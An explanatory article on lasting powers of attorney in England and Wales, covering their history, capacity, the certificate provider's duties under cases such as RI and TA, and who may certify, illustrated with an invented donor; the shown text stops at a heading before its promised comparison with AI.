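# Lasting powers of attorney in England and Wales: certificate providers, registration, and whether a similar check could govern grants of authority to AI

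## What is a lasting power of attorney, and who takes part in making one?

A lasting power of attorney (LPA) is a legal document by which an adult in England and Wales, the donor, authorises someone else, the attorney, to make decisions for them, including after the donor has lost the mental capacity to decide. The attorney is usually a relative or friend and need not be a lawyer. The legal basis for LPAs is the UK Parliament's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (2005), which came fully into force on 1 October 2007. The Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) is the government agency that registers LPAs and investigates complaints about attorneys. Its *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) puts the number of powers on its register at 10.6 million, including some of an older kind.

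Before an LPA takes effect, a certificate provider, who must be independent of the attorneys, has to certify that the donor understands the document and that nobody is using fraud or pressure to obtain it. The OPG must then register it. Parliament adopted this arrangement after two decades with a simpler document, which had replaced a power of attorney that ended when the donor lost mental capacity.

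### From ordinary powers to lasting ones

An ordinary power of attorney is a form of agency. The attorney's decisions are as valid as the donor's own, but the power to make them comes entirely from the donor. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Misuse of Enduring Powers of Attorney* explains that an agent cannot have greater powers than the person who appointed the agent, so if the donor can no longer make a decision, neither can the attorney. The reasoning is the same across the common-law countries. The case usually cited for the rule is *Yonge v Toynbee*, an English case of 1910. CLIC, a Hong Kong legal information service, cites it for the point that the agent's authority ends automatically when the donor loses capacity.

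This defeated the purpose for anyone who signed a power of attorney as insurance against dementia. Hansard (1984), the official record of parliamentary debates, records the Lord Chancellor, Lord Hailsham, explaining the problem to the House of Lords on 3 December 1984. The week before, he had heard of a man who held his mother's power of attorney. When she became mentally incapable, the son learned that he could therefore no longer handle her affairs. He could only ask the Court of Protection, which deals with the affairs of people who lack capacity, to appoint a receiver. That could be complicated and expensive, and it needed medical evidence that the mother was completely incapacitated. The law offered nothing for what Hailsham called the "twilight period" between full capacity and none.

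His Bill followed, almost unchanged, a draft by the Law Commission, the body that proposes law reforms, and became the UK Parliament's *Enduring Powers of Attorney Act 1985* (1985). An enduring power of attorney (EPA) survived the donor's loss of capacity. But once the attorney had reason to believe that the donor was becoming mentally incapable, the attorney had to notify the donor and several relatives, then apply to the court to register the document. Until the court dealt with the application, the attorney could do little more than maintain the donor and prevent losses to the estate. The notice gave the donor a chance to reply that they were not losing capacity.

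The weak point was how much depended on the attorney. The form had to explain its effect and include a statement that the donor had read it or heard it read, but no independent person had to check whether the donor understood any of it. Years later, the attorney decided when the donor was losing mental capacity, and no doctor had to agree. That judgement also triggered the only outside check, so an attorney could avoid scrutiny by saying nothing and continuing to act. In the 1984 debate Lord Elwyn-Jones, a former Lord Chancellor, called dishonesty by attorneys "happily, a rare event", but gave no figures.

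EPAs also covered only property and money. In 1995 the Law Commission published a further report, *Mental Incapacity*, which the Ministry of Justice's *Memorandum to the Justice Select Committee* identifies as the start of the push for the 2005 Act. *Mental incapacity*, a commentary on that report, describes the report's proposal for a "continuing power of attorney", which became the LPA. This power would cover health care and personal welfare as well as property, and would require the attorney to act in the donor's best interests.

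The LPA introduced two safeguards that the EPA lacked. One is the certificate, which Schedule 1 to the 2005 Act makes part of the document. The other is that an LPA must be registered before the attorney can use it, whereas an EPA attorney could act without registration until the donor began to lose mental capacity and then had to register the power. Under section 9, a document that breaks the rules on form, certificate or registration "confers no authority".

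Early registration lets the donor make a new LPA if the OPG finds a serious mistake in the form while the donor still has capacity. If the mistake comes to light afterwards, it may be too late. But the change also removed a warning to the donor's relatives. When an EPA was registered, they learned that the attorney thought the donor was losing capacity, at about the time it was happening. A donor may register an LPA at 60 and need it at 82, and Schedule 1 requires no fresh notice to anybody when the attorney starts to use it. The nearest substitute is guidance in the Department for Constitutional Affairs' *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Code of Practice* (2007) that an attorney who begins to act under a long-dormant LPA should tell the OPG.

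Nobody has been able to make a new enduring power of attorney (EPA) since 1 October 2007. But EPAs that donors signed before then are still valid, and attorneys can still register and use them (The Transparency Project, *Lasting powers of attorney in the news*).

### The two types

A property and financial affairs LPA covers matters such as running bank accounts, claiming benefits and pensions, paying bills, investing, and buying or selling a home. A health and welfare LPA covers medical treatment, care arrangements, where the donor lives, and daily matters such as diet and dress. Each has its own form, and authority under one does not extend to the other. For example, a property LPA that lets a daughter sell her mother's house does not give her a say in which care home her mother moves to.

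The types also differ in when the attorney can act. Under a health and welfare LPA, the attorney may make a decision only when the donor lacks capacity to make it, or when the attorney reasonably believes so. Even then, the attorney cannot consent to or refuse life-sustaining treatment unless the donor expressly gave that power.

The donor of a property LPA chooses whether the attorney can act as soon as the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) has registered the document, or only once the donor has lost capacity. Immediate use suits people who are going abroad, find it physically hard to get to a bank, or no longer want to manage their money. The OPG's guide *LP12 Make and register your lasting power of attorney* (2026) tells donors that an attorney acting while they still have capacity needs their permission. If the donor chooses the second option, banks sometimes want written confirmation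 that the donor has lost capacity before they will deal with the attorney. Immediate use avoids this, but it gives someone else access to the donor's accounts years before that may be necessary.

### What capacity means

A donor must have capacity at the moment of signing, and capacity later governs when a welfare attorney may step in. The definition is in sections 2 and 3 of the 2005 Act. A person lacks capacity in relation to a matter if, at the relevant time, they cannot make the decision for themselves because of an impairment or disturbance in the working of the mind or brain, whether permanent or temporary. Parliament then broke the ability to decide into four parts. The person must be able to:

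- understand the information relevant to the decision, if need be through an explanation in simple language or with visual aids;
- retain that information, though holding on to it for a short time can be enough;
- use or weigh it in reaching the decision;
- communicate the decision by any means, which for the OPG can include squeezing a hand or blinking.

Someone whose impairment prevents them from doing one of these things lacks capacity for that decision. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way and of not deciding.

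The test applies to one decision at one time. In the OPG's example, a person may be able to choose what to buy for dinner but not to understand and arrange home insurance. So a donor who can no longer manage a share portfolio might still be able to choose a trusted daughter to manage it.

Parliament added three protections to this test for the person whose capacity is in doubt. Everyone must assume that an adult has capacity unless someone establishes, on the balance of probabilities, that they do not. Before concluding that the person cannot decide, others must take all practicable steps to help them do so. An unwise decision does not by itself show a lack of capacity, so a donor who appoints an irresponsible son as attorney may be making a bad mistake with full capacity.

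The certificate is slightly at odds with the presumption of capacity. For most purposes, such as signing a lease or giving away their savings, adults don't need anyone to certify that they understand what they are doing. The extra step is probably justified for an LPA because the donor can cancel it only while they have capacity, and its main use begins after they lose capacity, when they can no longer undo a mistake themselves.

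### Who can be an attorney, and what attorneys owe

Under section 10 of the 2005 Act, an attorney must be an individual aged 18 or over. For property and financial affairs, the donor may instead appoint a trust corporation, typically part of a bank or law firm, but may not appoint a person who is bankrupt or subject to a debt relief order. A bankrupt person may still be a health and welfare attorney. The section contains no test of skill or honesty, and leaves the donor to judge the attorney's character.

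A donor with several attorneys can appoint them to act jointly, so that all must agree on every decision, or "jointly and severally", so that each can act alone. The donor can also require joint agreement for some decisions only, such as the sale of a house. If the donor doesn't specify, the law treats the appointment as joint. This is riskier for donors who don't realise that one joint attorney's death can end the whole LPA unless they have provided for it. Donors may name replacement attorneys, but attorneys may not choose their own successors.

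The attorney's main duty is to act in the donor's best interests, and section 4 sets out how to determine them. The attorney must consider whether the donor may regain capacity and whether the decision could wait. They must involve the donor as far as practicable and take account of the donor's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. They must also consult carers and others with an interest in the donor's welfare, where practicable and appropriate. In an example from the Department for Constitutional Affairs, a solicitor acts for Mr Young, a long-standing member of the Green Party whose LPA doesn't mention ethical investment. The solicitor invests only in socially and environmentally responsible companies because Mr Young would have cared about this.

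An attorney who has gone through these steps complies with the section if they reasonably believe that the decision is in the donor's best interests, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. But attorneys do not have the donor's freedom to be foolish with the donor's money.

General agency law also requires attorneys to take reasonable care, keep accounts, and normally keep the donor's money separate from their own. They must not profit from the position or hand decisions to someone else without authority. Parliament also limited gifts. An attorney can give presents on customary occasions such as birthdays and weddings, and can donate to charities the donor supported or might have supported, if the amounts are reasonable for the size of the estate. Anything larger needs the approval of the Court of Protection. The court can also remove an attorney or cancel an LPA.

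Attorneys do all this with little routine supervision. They do not have to send the OPG a yearly report, as deputies do. The Court of Protection appoints a deputy for someone who has lost capacity without making a suitable LPA.

### One donor, from form to use

Doreen Pugh, an invented donor, is a 76-year-old widow in Wrexham whose husband always dealt with the bank. She decides to make a property and financial affairs LPA. She names her daughter Siân and her son Owen as attorneys, jointly and severally, and lets them act as soon as the OPG has registered the LPA. She also takes up the option of naming a person to notify, her sister Eirlys, who will be told of the application to register and may object.

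Doreen signs first. A neighbour watches her do it and signs straight afterwards as witness, vouching only for the signature. The certificate provider is Helen, a friend from the choir who has known Doreen well for nine years. Helen then talks the document over with Doreen in private, as the OPG recommends, and signs the certificate. Siân and Owen sign after Helen, each in front of a witness, and by signing they take on an attorney's duties. If Owen had signed before Helen, the OPG would have refused to register the document.

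Doreen then completes the application to register. She sends Eirlys the official notice and posts the form to the OPG. Eirlys has three weeks to object, but she needs a recognised ground, such as fraud or pressure; thinking Owen a poor choice is not enough. The OPG must wait four weeks before it can register the LPA, and checks it for errors in that time. According to the government's page *Make a lasting power of attorney*, the process takes 8 to 10 weeks if the application contains no mistakes. The OPG then returns the stamped document, and the power is in effect.

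That winter Doreen has a hip operation, and Siân pays the gas bill for her, with her permission. Doreen remains in charge of her money and could cancel the LPA by signing a deed of revocation. Four years later she has dementia. Siân and Owen cannot assume from the diagnosis that she lacks capacity, and must consider for each decision whether she can still make it. She can choose what to spend on a grandchild's birthday, but she can no longer weigh up the sale of her bungalow, even with help, so they make that decision in her best interests. Their LPA does not cover where she should live afterwards, because that is a welfare decision. Doreen never made a health and welfare LPA and no longer has the capacity to make one, so if her children want that authority, they will have to apply to the Court of Protection.

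## What must the donor understand, and how should the certificate provider check it?

When Helen signs the certificate on Doreen Pugh's form, she gives her opinion on three matters, which the UK Parliament set out in paragraph 2(1)(e) of Schedule 1 to the 2005 Act. Her opinion is that, at the time Doreen signs the LPA:

- Doreen understands the purpose of the document and the scope of the authority it confers;
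- nobody is using fraud or undue pressure to induce her to create an LPA;
- nothing else would prevent the document from creating one.

Helen does not guarantee any of this, and her opinion covers only the moment of signing. If Doreen develops dementia four years later, the certificate is still valid.

Doreen confirms on the form that she has read the official explanation of LPAs, or has had it read to her, and that she wants her attorneys to be able to decide for her once she lacks capacity. But people sign statements like that without reading them, so an outsider has to find out what she understood.

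### Purpose and scope

Parliament did not list what a donor must understand, but Poole J, a High Court judge, did so in June 2022 in *Public Guardian v RI*. The LPA in that case was by then more than twelve years old.

The donor, RD, had a learning disability and chronic schizophrenia, and had lived with his mother for most of his life. Elliot, who was the Public Guardian's barrister in the case, describes how the LPA came about in *Approach to retrospective determinations of LPA capacity clarified*. In December 2009 RD's mother went to a solicitors' firm about her own will and how to protect him after her death. A legal executive there advised her to put RD's inheritance in trust and arrange an LPA for him. Some days later RD came to the office at her request. The legal executive interviewed him in private and gave the certificate, and RD appointed his mother and two brothers to look after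 his property and money.

In 2019 the manager of RD's care home raised concerns with the OPG about how RD's finances were being handled. According to the law report, *The Public Guardian v RI & ors* (2022), the court was satisfied that everyone had tried to act in RD's best interests, and nobody suggested fraud. But the investigation raised doubts about the LPA itself. A consultant psychiatrist, Dr Ntanda, assessed RD that July and found that he could not manage his finances or revoke the LPA. In Ntanda's opinion, RD had "most likely" lacked the capacity to make it in 2009.

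To decide the point, Poole J had to say what information RD would have needed to understand. He listed:

- the effect of the LPA;
- who the attorneys are;
- the scope of their powers, and the fact that the 2005 Act restricts how they use them;
- when they can use those powers, including that the donor must first have executed the LPA;
- which assets the LPA covers;
- the donor's power to revoke it while they have capacity;
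- the pros and cons of making this particular LPA and of not making it.

He also gave a shorter version, in which donors should at the very least understand what an LPA is, why they want one, whom they are appointing and why, and what powers the attorney will get. The case concerned property and money, but Hill Dickinson's *Capacity to execute a Lasting Power of Attorney (LPA)* advises that the same principles are likely to apply to health and welfare LPAs.

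Poole J warned against setting the threshold for capacity too high. A donor can have capacity without understanding every provision, or every possible consequence of making or not making the LPA, if they can follow an explanation suited to them. *Capacity to execute a lasting power of attorney*, an article for nurses, argues that a demanding threshold would discriminate against vulnerable people. The donor does need to understand the reasonably foreseeable consequences. The solicitors' firm Stone King extends these to the consequences of making the power in different terms or appointing different people.

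Doreen should understand that Siân or Owen could sell her bungalow, that a dishonest attorney could take her savings, and that without an LPA her children might have to go to court for the same authority. She doesn't need to predict whether she will get dementia, how much the bungalow will sell for, or how the bank will treat her children when they present the document.

It is less clear whether the donor must be able to make the decisions she is handing over. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2022) notes that *RI* does not settle this, but finds the judgment consistent with the view that someone can make an LPA without capacity for every decision it covers. It would be odd to require that capacity, because many of the people who most need someone else to manage their money would then be unable to make an LPA.

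RD did not meet even the modest standard. His learning disability was lifelong and, in the psychiatrist's view, its effect on his thinking was stable. So if RD couldn't understand or retain information about an LPA in 2019, he probably couldn't have done so ten years earlier. His family replied that his condition had worsened, along with his behaviour, and that the legal executive had found him capable at the time. The court preferred the psychiatrist's evidence. Community Living's *When power of attorney is invalid* concludes that a donor needs to do more than know they need help and go along with the idea.

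The legal executive would have been the family's best witness, but nobody could find him. Community Living reports that on the form he described his own credentials, including "long term experience in creating EPAs and LPAs". The court had no account of what he asked RD, what RD replied, or how he allowed for RD's disability. He may have done the job well, but without notes his certificate carried little weight against a psychiatrist's assessment from a decade later.

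Poole J directed the Public Guardian to cancel the registration. The LPA had never been valid, but the attorneys had legal protection for what they had done because none of them knew that RD lacked capacity.

### Who has to prove it?

In *RI* the judge began from the presumption of capacity. The Public Guardian therefore had to show, on the balance of probabilities, that RD had lacked capacity in 2009, and did so. RD's relatives had no lawyer and apparently made no legal arguments, so nobody tested whether the presumption was the right starting point.

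39 Essex Chambers think it may be wrong. Parliament wrote the presumption of capacity in the present tense: a person "must be assumed to have capacity". The duty to help people decide is also in the present tense, and nobody can now help a person with a decision they made in 2009. The court was using its power under section 22 of the Act to determine whether the requirements for an LPA were met, and that section places the burden of proof on neither side.

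They suggest a comparison with wills and lifetime gifts. In those cases the court first presumes capacity, but once someone raises a proper doubt, whoever relies on the document has to produce evidence that the person who made it had capacity. Lush, who later became Senior Judge of the Court of Protection, made a similar complaint to a parliamentary committee in 2003, when the Act was still a draft. He imagined a woman of 85 with vascular dementia who writes a £5,000 cheque to a door-to-door salesman she has never met. He thought the salesman should have to prove that she understood what she was doing, and that a presumption that always favours capacity can protect abusers.

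This would have made no difference to RD, who lost even under the rule more favourable to the LPA. But it could matter a great deal where the evidence is evenly balanced or there is almost none. If the burden of proof can shift, an attorney whose certificate provider kept no notes may be unable to meet it.

### Fraud and undue pressure

Helen can test what Doreen understands by asking her. Pressure is harder to detect, because people Helen may never meet have most of the evidence, and a frightened donor has good reason to hide the pressure.

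Schedule 1 does not define undue pressure. The Office of the Public Guardian's *Guidance for people who want to make a lasting power of attorney*, written for an earlier version of the form, says in everyday terms that the certificate provider confirms that nobody is pressuring, tricking or forcing the donor. The word "undue" leaves room for ordinary family persuasion. Siân may have nagged her mother, Doreen, about an LPA for a year, downloaded the form and filled in the addresses, and none of that is improper if Doreen is free to say no.

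In *RI*, the donor's mother started the process with only good intentions. Elliot treats the case as a warning to certificate providers about situations where a loving relative initiates the LPA and the donor's capacity is unclear. A donor who barely understands what an LPA is will tend to sign whatever a trusted parent gives them. Such a donor hasn't really made a decision, even though nobody has pressured them in the ordinary sense.

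A choice that is out of character is worth asking about. The Law Society's *Working with clients who may lack mental capacity* reminds solicitors that an unwise decision may be a sign of incapacity or undue influence. If a donor suddenly drops two of her three children as attorneys, Helen should ask why, even though the donor may have excellent reasons.

Fraud can be simpler to catch. If Owen had told his mother that the form was for a council tax discount, Helen would discover this by asking Doreen what the document is for. If he had added himself as sole attorney after his mother had read the form, Helen would discover it by comparing Doreen's account with the form. The current guide from the Office of the Public Guardian tells certificate providers to read section 8, on legal rights and responsibilities, and section 10, which contains the certificate. Helen also needs to read the pages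 that name the attorneys and set out their powers, or she will not notice if Doreen describes a different document.

### Nothing else that prevents an LPA

The last statement covers every other legal obstacle, such as an attorney who is under age or, for a property LPA, bankrupt. A choir friend acting as certificate provider cannot be expected to check insolvency records. She is only giving an opinion, so it is probably enough that she has asked sensible questions and knows of no such problem.

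The Office of the Public Guardian paraphrases this statement as "no other reason for concern", which is looser than the Act. Helen might be concerned that Owen is hopeless with money, but that doesn't prevent an LPA from being created, so on the wording of the Act she could still sign.

The Ministry of Justice and the Law Society have disagreed about whether the certificate covers mental capacity. *Modernising Lasting Powers of Attorney*, the ministry's response to a 2021 consultation, says that people who think the certificate provider assesses capacity are mistaken. Its reasoning is that the donor is presumed to have capacity, so without evidence to the contrary, the provider has to judge only whether the donor understands the document. The Law Society had told the ministry that this position "is wrong and should be corrected".

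39 Essex Chambers describe a gap in the ministry's reading. Understanding is one of four abilities that make up capacity, so a donor might understand an LPA but be unable to use or weigh the consequences of making one. The certificate provider could then truthfully certify understanding, and the OPG would register an LPA that the donor had no capacity to make.

The wording about other obstacles may close much of this gap. Section 9 of the Act makes the donor's capacity a condition of a valid LPA, so if the donor lacks capacity, the provider can't honestly certify that nothing prevents the document from creating one. The ministry could answer that the provider is entitled to presume capacity, which is fair with most donors. But a donor might describe the LPA perfectly and be unable to see why it matters that her chosen attorney emptied her account last year. A provider who hears that has evidence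 against the presumption and shouldn't sign.

Judges have tended to assume that assessing the donor's capacity is part of the certificate provider's role. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *LPAs* notes that both Poole J in *RI* and Lieven J in the next important case did so. Ministers have since moved a little towards that view. In a written answer of April 2023, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Powers of Attorney* (2023), the justice minister Mike Freer wrote that certificate providers should be mindful of the part that the four-part test of ability to decide plays in their role. Proposals to settle the question during the passage of the Powers of Attorney Act 2023 failed.

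### Is a signed certificate enough? TA v Public Guardian

The courts have been much clearer that a certificate provider must do more than sign. The leading case is *TA v Public Guardian*, which Lieven J, another High Court judge, decided in December 2023.

The donor, KA, was a 92-year-old woman with a daughter, TA, and two sons. On 5 June 2019 she made an LPA for her property and affairs, appointing all three children, and on 27 July 2020 she revoked it (Dunkley, *Importance Of The Duties Of The Certificate Provider*). She then made two new LPAs, one for property and financial affairs in January 2021 and one for health and welfare that April (Wyard, 2024, *Court of Protection Property and Affairs Update*). Both named TA as sole attorney, and the OPG registered both. The certificate provider for both, called X in the judgment, was TA's former mother-in-law and a family friend.

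In September 2021 one of the sons instructed solicitors, hoping that his mother would revoke the new LPAs and appoint all three children again. His solicitor visited KA and concluded that she no longer had the capacity to make another LPA. The OPG investigated, and a Court of Protection visitor visited her. *TA v The Public Guardian 2023* (Today's Wills and Probate) reports that KA told the visitor she did not know why her daughter was her only attorney. According to *LPAs and the duties of a certificate provider* (Burges Salmon), she thought that all three children were her attorneys and would make decisions together.

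That is weaker evidence than it looks. *TA v The Public Guardian* (2024) dates KA's wish to have all three children act together to December 2021, eleven months after she signed the first of the new LPAs and three months after a solicitor had found that she lacked capacity. She might have understood the arrangement in January and forgotten it by December.

The LPAs failed because of X's own description of what she had done. She told the OPG, "I just asked her if she was happy about it, and she was." They had spoken by telephone, and X expected that KA's partner had been in the room. KA had sounded cheerful and like her usual self, so X did not feel that KA was under pressure. KA had expressed no particular wishes to X about who her attorneys should be or how they should act.

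The Public Guardian asked the Court of Protection to cancel both LPAs. Judge McCabe held that certificate providers must take some steps to satisfy themselves of the three matters, because the Act calls for an opinion and "not merely the witnessing of a signature". One question about whether KA was happy fell far short of this, and the judge found it hard to see how X could have satisfied herself about KA's understanding, or the absence of pressure, without asking the sort of questions that the OPG's investigator later put to X.

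TA appealed. Her barrister, Fay Collinson, argued that Parliament had required a certificate, that there was one, and that the court could look no further. This argument has some merit, because banks and hospitals act on registered LPAs and want to know that they are valid. It also seems harsh that a donor can lose her LPA because somebody else was lazy, when she can no longer make another.

Lieven J rejected the argument for several reasons, which Mental Capacity Law and Policy quotes at length. The plainest was based on the text, which requires the certificate to contain an opinion on three specific matters. A person who has, for example, never spoken to the donor has no such opinion to give. Section 22 allows the court to determine whether any of the requirements for an LPA have been met, including whether the provider really formed the opinion. She thought the paragraph would become "a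 nonsense" if a piece of paper in the right form were sufficient.

She then explained that the certificate is the safeguard for a donor who has full capacity but has not read the LPA, since nobody could later set that LPA aside for lack of capacity. The court can cancel an LPA afterwards, but only if somebody raises the issue. Often nobody will, perhaps because the donor has no one else who is concerned, or because the OPG knows nothing of the circumstances. The check therefore has to work at the time of signing, because many donors will not get another.

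The appeal failed and both LPAs were invalid. KA had already revoked the 2019 LPA, and if her son's solicitor was right, she could not make a new one. So the ruling protects future donors, but it disadvantaged KA, who was left needing a deputy or some other court order.

### How good must the opinion be?

*TA* leaves open what happens when a certificate provider formed an opinion but did so badly. Judge McCabe wrote that providers must satisfy themselves that their opinion is "reasonably held". Lieven J agreed with the result and the judge's general approach, but her reasons concern whether an opinion existed at all. She did not have to go further, because nobody argued on appeal that X had formed the required opinion.

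The difference could decide a case. Suppose Helen asks Doreen nothing, because after nine years of choir practice she is sure that Doreen understands her own affairs and would never let anyone push her around. Her opinion is honest and may be correct. The certificate might survive if honesty is enough, but it fails if the opinion must also be reasonable and rest on some steps taken to check it, because Helen cannot tell from nine years of friendship whether Doreen has understood this document.

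Or suppose Helen asks a dozen good questions but misjudges the answers. McCabe denied that she was imposing "supremely onerous duties", so an honest mistake after a proper conversation should not make an LPA invalid for lack of a certificate. The court could still cancel it if the donor had lacked capacity. On either reading, a provider who asks about all three matters and listens to the replies is probably safe.

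The provider's identity can also matter. Rose (2026) reports in *Fraudster turned will writer "should not have certified LPAs"* that the Court of Protection cancelled six LPAs because the certificate provider was a convicted fraudster.

### Witnesses and capacity assessments

People often confuse the certificate with the witness's signature, which confirms only that the donor signed. Some respondents to the Ministry of Justice's consultation wrongly thought that the witness tests the donor's understanding. In the same consultation, members of the Court of Protection Bar Association reported that they had rarely known anyone to ask an LPA witness for evidence in a dispute about validity. Certificate providers more commonly have to explain what they did.

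The same person may act as certificate provider and witness the donor's signature, and many professionals do both. But the certificate provider doesn't legally have to be present when the donor signs, even though her opinion is about that moment. The ministry called this "an oddity" and has considered merging the two roles for the donor's signature.

The other source of confusion is the formal capacity assessment, in which a doctor, social worker or other suitably qualified person applies the test in sections 2 and 3 of the Act and records the reasons for their conclusion. Unlike the certificate, an assessment is not compulsory, and the law firm HCR Law says it is uncommon unless someone has reason to believe the donor lacks the capacity to appoint an attorney. It doesn't replace the certificate, because a psychiatrist might find that Doreen has capacity without asking whether Owen had threatened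 her.

Helen doesn't need an assessment to refuse, either. According to the ministry, believing that Doreen doesn't understand the document is reason enough not to sign, whatever the cause. A professional assessment is more useful when the certificate provider is inclined to sign but can foresee a challenge, for example because the donor has a diagnosis of dementia or a learning disability, or because the donor's children are already in dispute. In *RI*, Poole J listed the evidence that a court would ideally have in such a case, including the certificate provider's experience and recollections, medical and care records from around the time of signing, evidence from family and carers, and a reasoned opinion from a qualified assessor. This evidence is much easier to gather in the month of the signing than ten years later.

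### Helen interviews Doreen

Suppose Helen wants to do the job properly. She starts by reading the whole form, so that she can recognise a wrong answer. The Office of the Public Guardian's current guide suggests no questions in its section on certificate providers, but the Office's older guidance lists fourteen, which are still a good basis for the conversation.

Siân has driven Helen over and is making tea. Helen likes Siân and suspects nothing, but asks her to go for a walk because she would learn less from Doreen with an attorney in the next room. X could not even say for certain who had been with KA during their telephone call.

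Helen asks Doreen to explain what the form does, rather than asking whether she understands it. She avoids questions that Doreen can answer with a yes, because people say yes out of politeness or tiredness, or to hide that they have lost track of the conversation.

Doreen says, "It's so Siân and Owen can see to the bank and the bills. They can start as soon as it comes back, if I ask them to, and if my mind goes they'll just carry on. They could sell this place if they had to. I can tear it up as long as I've still got my marbles."

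Doreen has given a good answer, covering in her own words the effect of the LPA, the attorneys, the assets, the timing and her right to revoke. (Revoking it takes a deed, but she has understood that she can change her mind and that one day it may be too late.) Two things on Poole J's list are missing, so Helen asks what the children are not allowed to do, and what would happen if Doreen never made an LPA. Doreen replies that the money has to be spent for her good and not theirs, and that without an LPA they would have to go to court, as her cousin's family did.

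Helen then asks Doreen why she chose these two attorneys. Doreen explains that Siân is careful and Owen isn't, but she doesn't want to hurt him, and Siân will be able to stop him doing anything daft. Whether it is wise to appoint Owen is Doreen's business, but she is wrong to think Siân will be able to stop him. She has appointed them jointly and severally, so Owen can act without asking his sister. Helen explains this and asks Doreen what she would do if Owen wanted to lend her savings to a friend. Doreen thinks for a while and says that in that case she would rather they both had to agree.

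Doreen has already signed the LPA, and a donor cannot change an LPA after signing it. Helen's certificate would have to state that Doreen understood the scope of the authority when she signed, and on this point she didn't. Doreen should therefore complete a new form. If Helen had talked to her first and then watched her sign, Doreen wouldn't have needed a new form, and Helen could also have been the witness. The rules on the order of signatures require only that Helen sign the certificate after Doreen signs the LPA, so the two could have talked beforehand.

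Suppose Doreen had answered the opening question by saying, "It's like my will. It says the children get the bungalow." That answer fails because she has mistaken the purpose of the document. Helen should not give up at once, since the Act requires people to help someone decide before concluding that they can't. She can explain in simpler words, use an example, or come back one morning when Doreen is fresher. Then she should put the question differently, so that Doreen can't pass by repeating the explanation. She might ask whether Siân could pay the gas bill from Doreen's account next month, while Doreen is alive and well. If Doreen still talks about who will inherit, Helen shouldn't sign.

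Some donors need more help than a friend can give without preparation. Mencap (2021) sets out a procedure for people with learning disabilities who are making a health and welfare LPA. A supporter first takes the donor through an easy-read guide at the donor's own pace and records their choices. The certificate provider then goes through the form with the donor, alongside the guide, and reads aloud the section on legal rights and the section the donor signs. With this procedure, RD might still have failed, but a court would have had a record of how people explained the LPA to him and what he chose.

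In a third possible answer, Doreen explains the LPA faultlessly, but when Helen asks why she is making it now, she says, "Owen says he can't keep coming round unless I get it signed. He told me what you'd ask. You won't tell him I was funny about it?" Doreen's understanding is excellent, but Helen must still refuse to sign the certificate unless she can satisfy herself that there is an innocent explanation. Owen has made his visits depend on the signature, he has prepared his mother for Helen's questions, and she is nervous about his reaction. The older guidance includes a question about whether the attorneys have supplied the donor with any of the answers.

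Helen can ask Doreen what would happen if she said no. If Doreen laughs and says Owen would sulk for a few days, this may be ordinary family friction. If Doreen says she would be left on her own, Helen should not sign, and can take her concerns to the OPG. Helen shouldn't ring Owen to hear his side, because that would reveal what his mother had said.

It would also have been useful to ask KA whether she had made an LPA before and whom she had appointed. She would then have had to explain why she had replaced three attorneys with one. She may have had a good reason, but the court never heard it because X didn't ask.

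Finally, Helen writes down a record of the conversation. Schedule 1 doesn't require this, but she may have to explain herself to a judge in fifteen years' time, when Doreen can't remember the conversation and Helen barely can. Wyard advises solicitors to record the questions, the answers, and why those answers led them to their opinion. A friend can do the same on a sheet of paper. Helen notes the date, the place, that Siân was out of the house, how long they talked, and what Doreen said in her own words, including the mistake about Owen and how they dealt with it. She signs the page, keeps it, and gives Doreen a copy to put with the LPA in case Helen can't be found later, as happened with the legal executive in *RI*.

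## Who may give the certificate, and do professionals do it better?

Helen may certify Doreen Pugh's LPA because she has known Doreen for nine years. She has no training in law, medicine or social work, and she doesn't need any. The rules on who may certify are in regulation 8 of the Lord Chancellor's *Lasting Powers of Attorney, Enduring Powers of Attorney and Public Guardian Regulations 2007*.

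The donor can choose anyone who has known them personally for at least two years by the day that person signs the certificate. The donor can instead choose someone who "reasonably considers" that their own professional skills and expertise make them competent to judge the three matters in the certificate. The regulation gives examples of such professionals, including registered health care professionals, barristers and solicitors, registered social workers, and independent mental capacity advocates, who represent people lacking capacity when there is no suitable relative or friend to consult.

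Neither route requires a licence, a course or an exam. The two-year rule doesn't require a close relationship, so a neighbour who has merely nodded to Doreen over the hedge for a decade could argue that he qualifies. Professionals judge their own competence, and because the listed professions are only examples, someone from an unlisted one can qualify too. The Law Society's *Can I be my aunt's certificate provider to create a lasting power of attorney?* describes the professional provider as someone who can show expertise in determining mental capacity. That standard is sensible, but the regulation doesn't state it explicitly, and its definition of a health care professional includes dentists and opticians.

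The Regulations once required two certificates if the donor named nobody to notify of the application to register. Ministers have since removed that requirement, so a donor who names nobody now needs only one certificate, which can come from a friend.

### Who may not certify

Regulation 8 also lists people who may not certify, even if they would otherwise qualify. It gives no reasons for excluding them, but most of the reasons are easy to guess.

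| Who may not certify | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| A family member of the donor | Relatives may expect to inherit, or may have taken sides in a family quarrel |
| An attorney under this LPA, or a member of an attorney's family | The attorney would be approving their own authority, or a relative would be doing it for them |
| An attorney under any other LPA or EPA the donor has made, even one the donor has revoked | A current attorney may want wider powers, and a former one may resent losing them |
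| A director or employee of a trust corporation that is acting as attorney | The corporation earns fees from managing the donor's money |
| A business partner or employee of the donor or of an attorney | Their income may depend on keeping that person happy |
| An owner, director, manager or employee of the care home where the donor lives, or a member of that person's family | The home takes the donor's fees and controls much of the donor's daily life |

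The rule about other powers of attorney can exclude a good candidate. If Doreen had named Helen as an attorney in 2015 and later changed her mind, Helen could never certify an LPA for her, even if they stayed friends.

The restrictions on witnesses are much lighter. The donor may not witness any signature on the form, and an attorney may witness only another attorney's. So Siân's husband could not certify Doreen's LPA, but he could witness her signature under the Regulations. The *LP12 Make and register your lasting power of attorney* guide, however, asks for an impartial witness.

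The "family member" exclusion causes the most doubt, because neither the Act nor the Regulations define the term. When a reader's aunt wanted them to certify her LPA, the Law Society said it would be advisable for the aunt to find someone else. It pointed to the LPA form, which excludes the families of the donor and the attorneys, "including husbands, wives, civil partners, in-laws and step-relatives", but it didn't say whether a niece or nephew is legally a family member.

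It is still unclear whether cousins and former in-laws count as family. In *TA v Public Guardian*, the certificate provider was the attorney's former mother-in-law, and even if a mother-in-law is family, she may not be after the couple divorce. The judges cancelled the LPAs because she had asked the donor so little, a reason that applied whether or not she was family. A donor should probably treat any doubtful relative as excluded, since finding somebody else may take an afternoon, while a mistake may come to light only when the donor can no longer make another LPA.

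### Whom the rules let through

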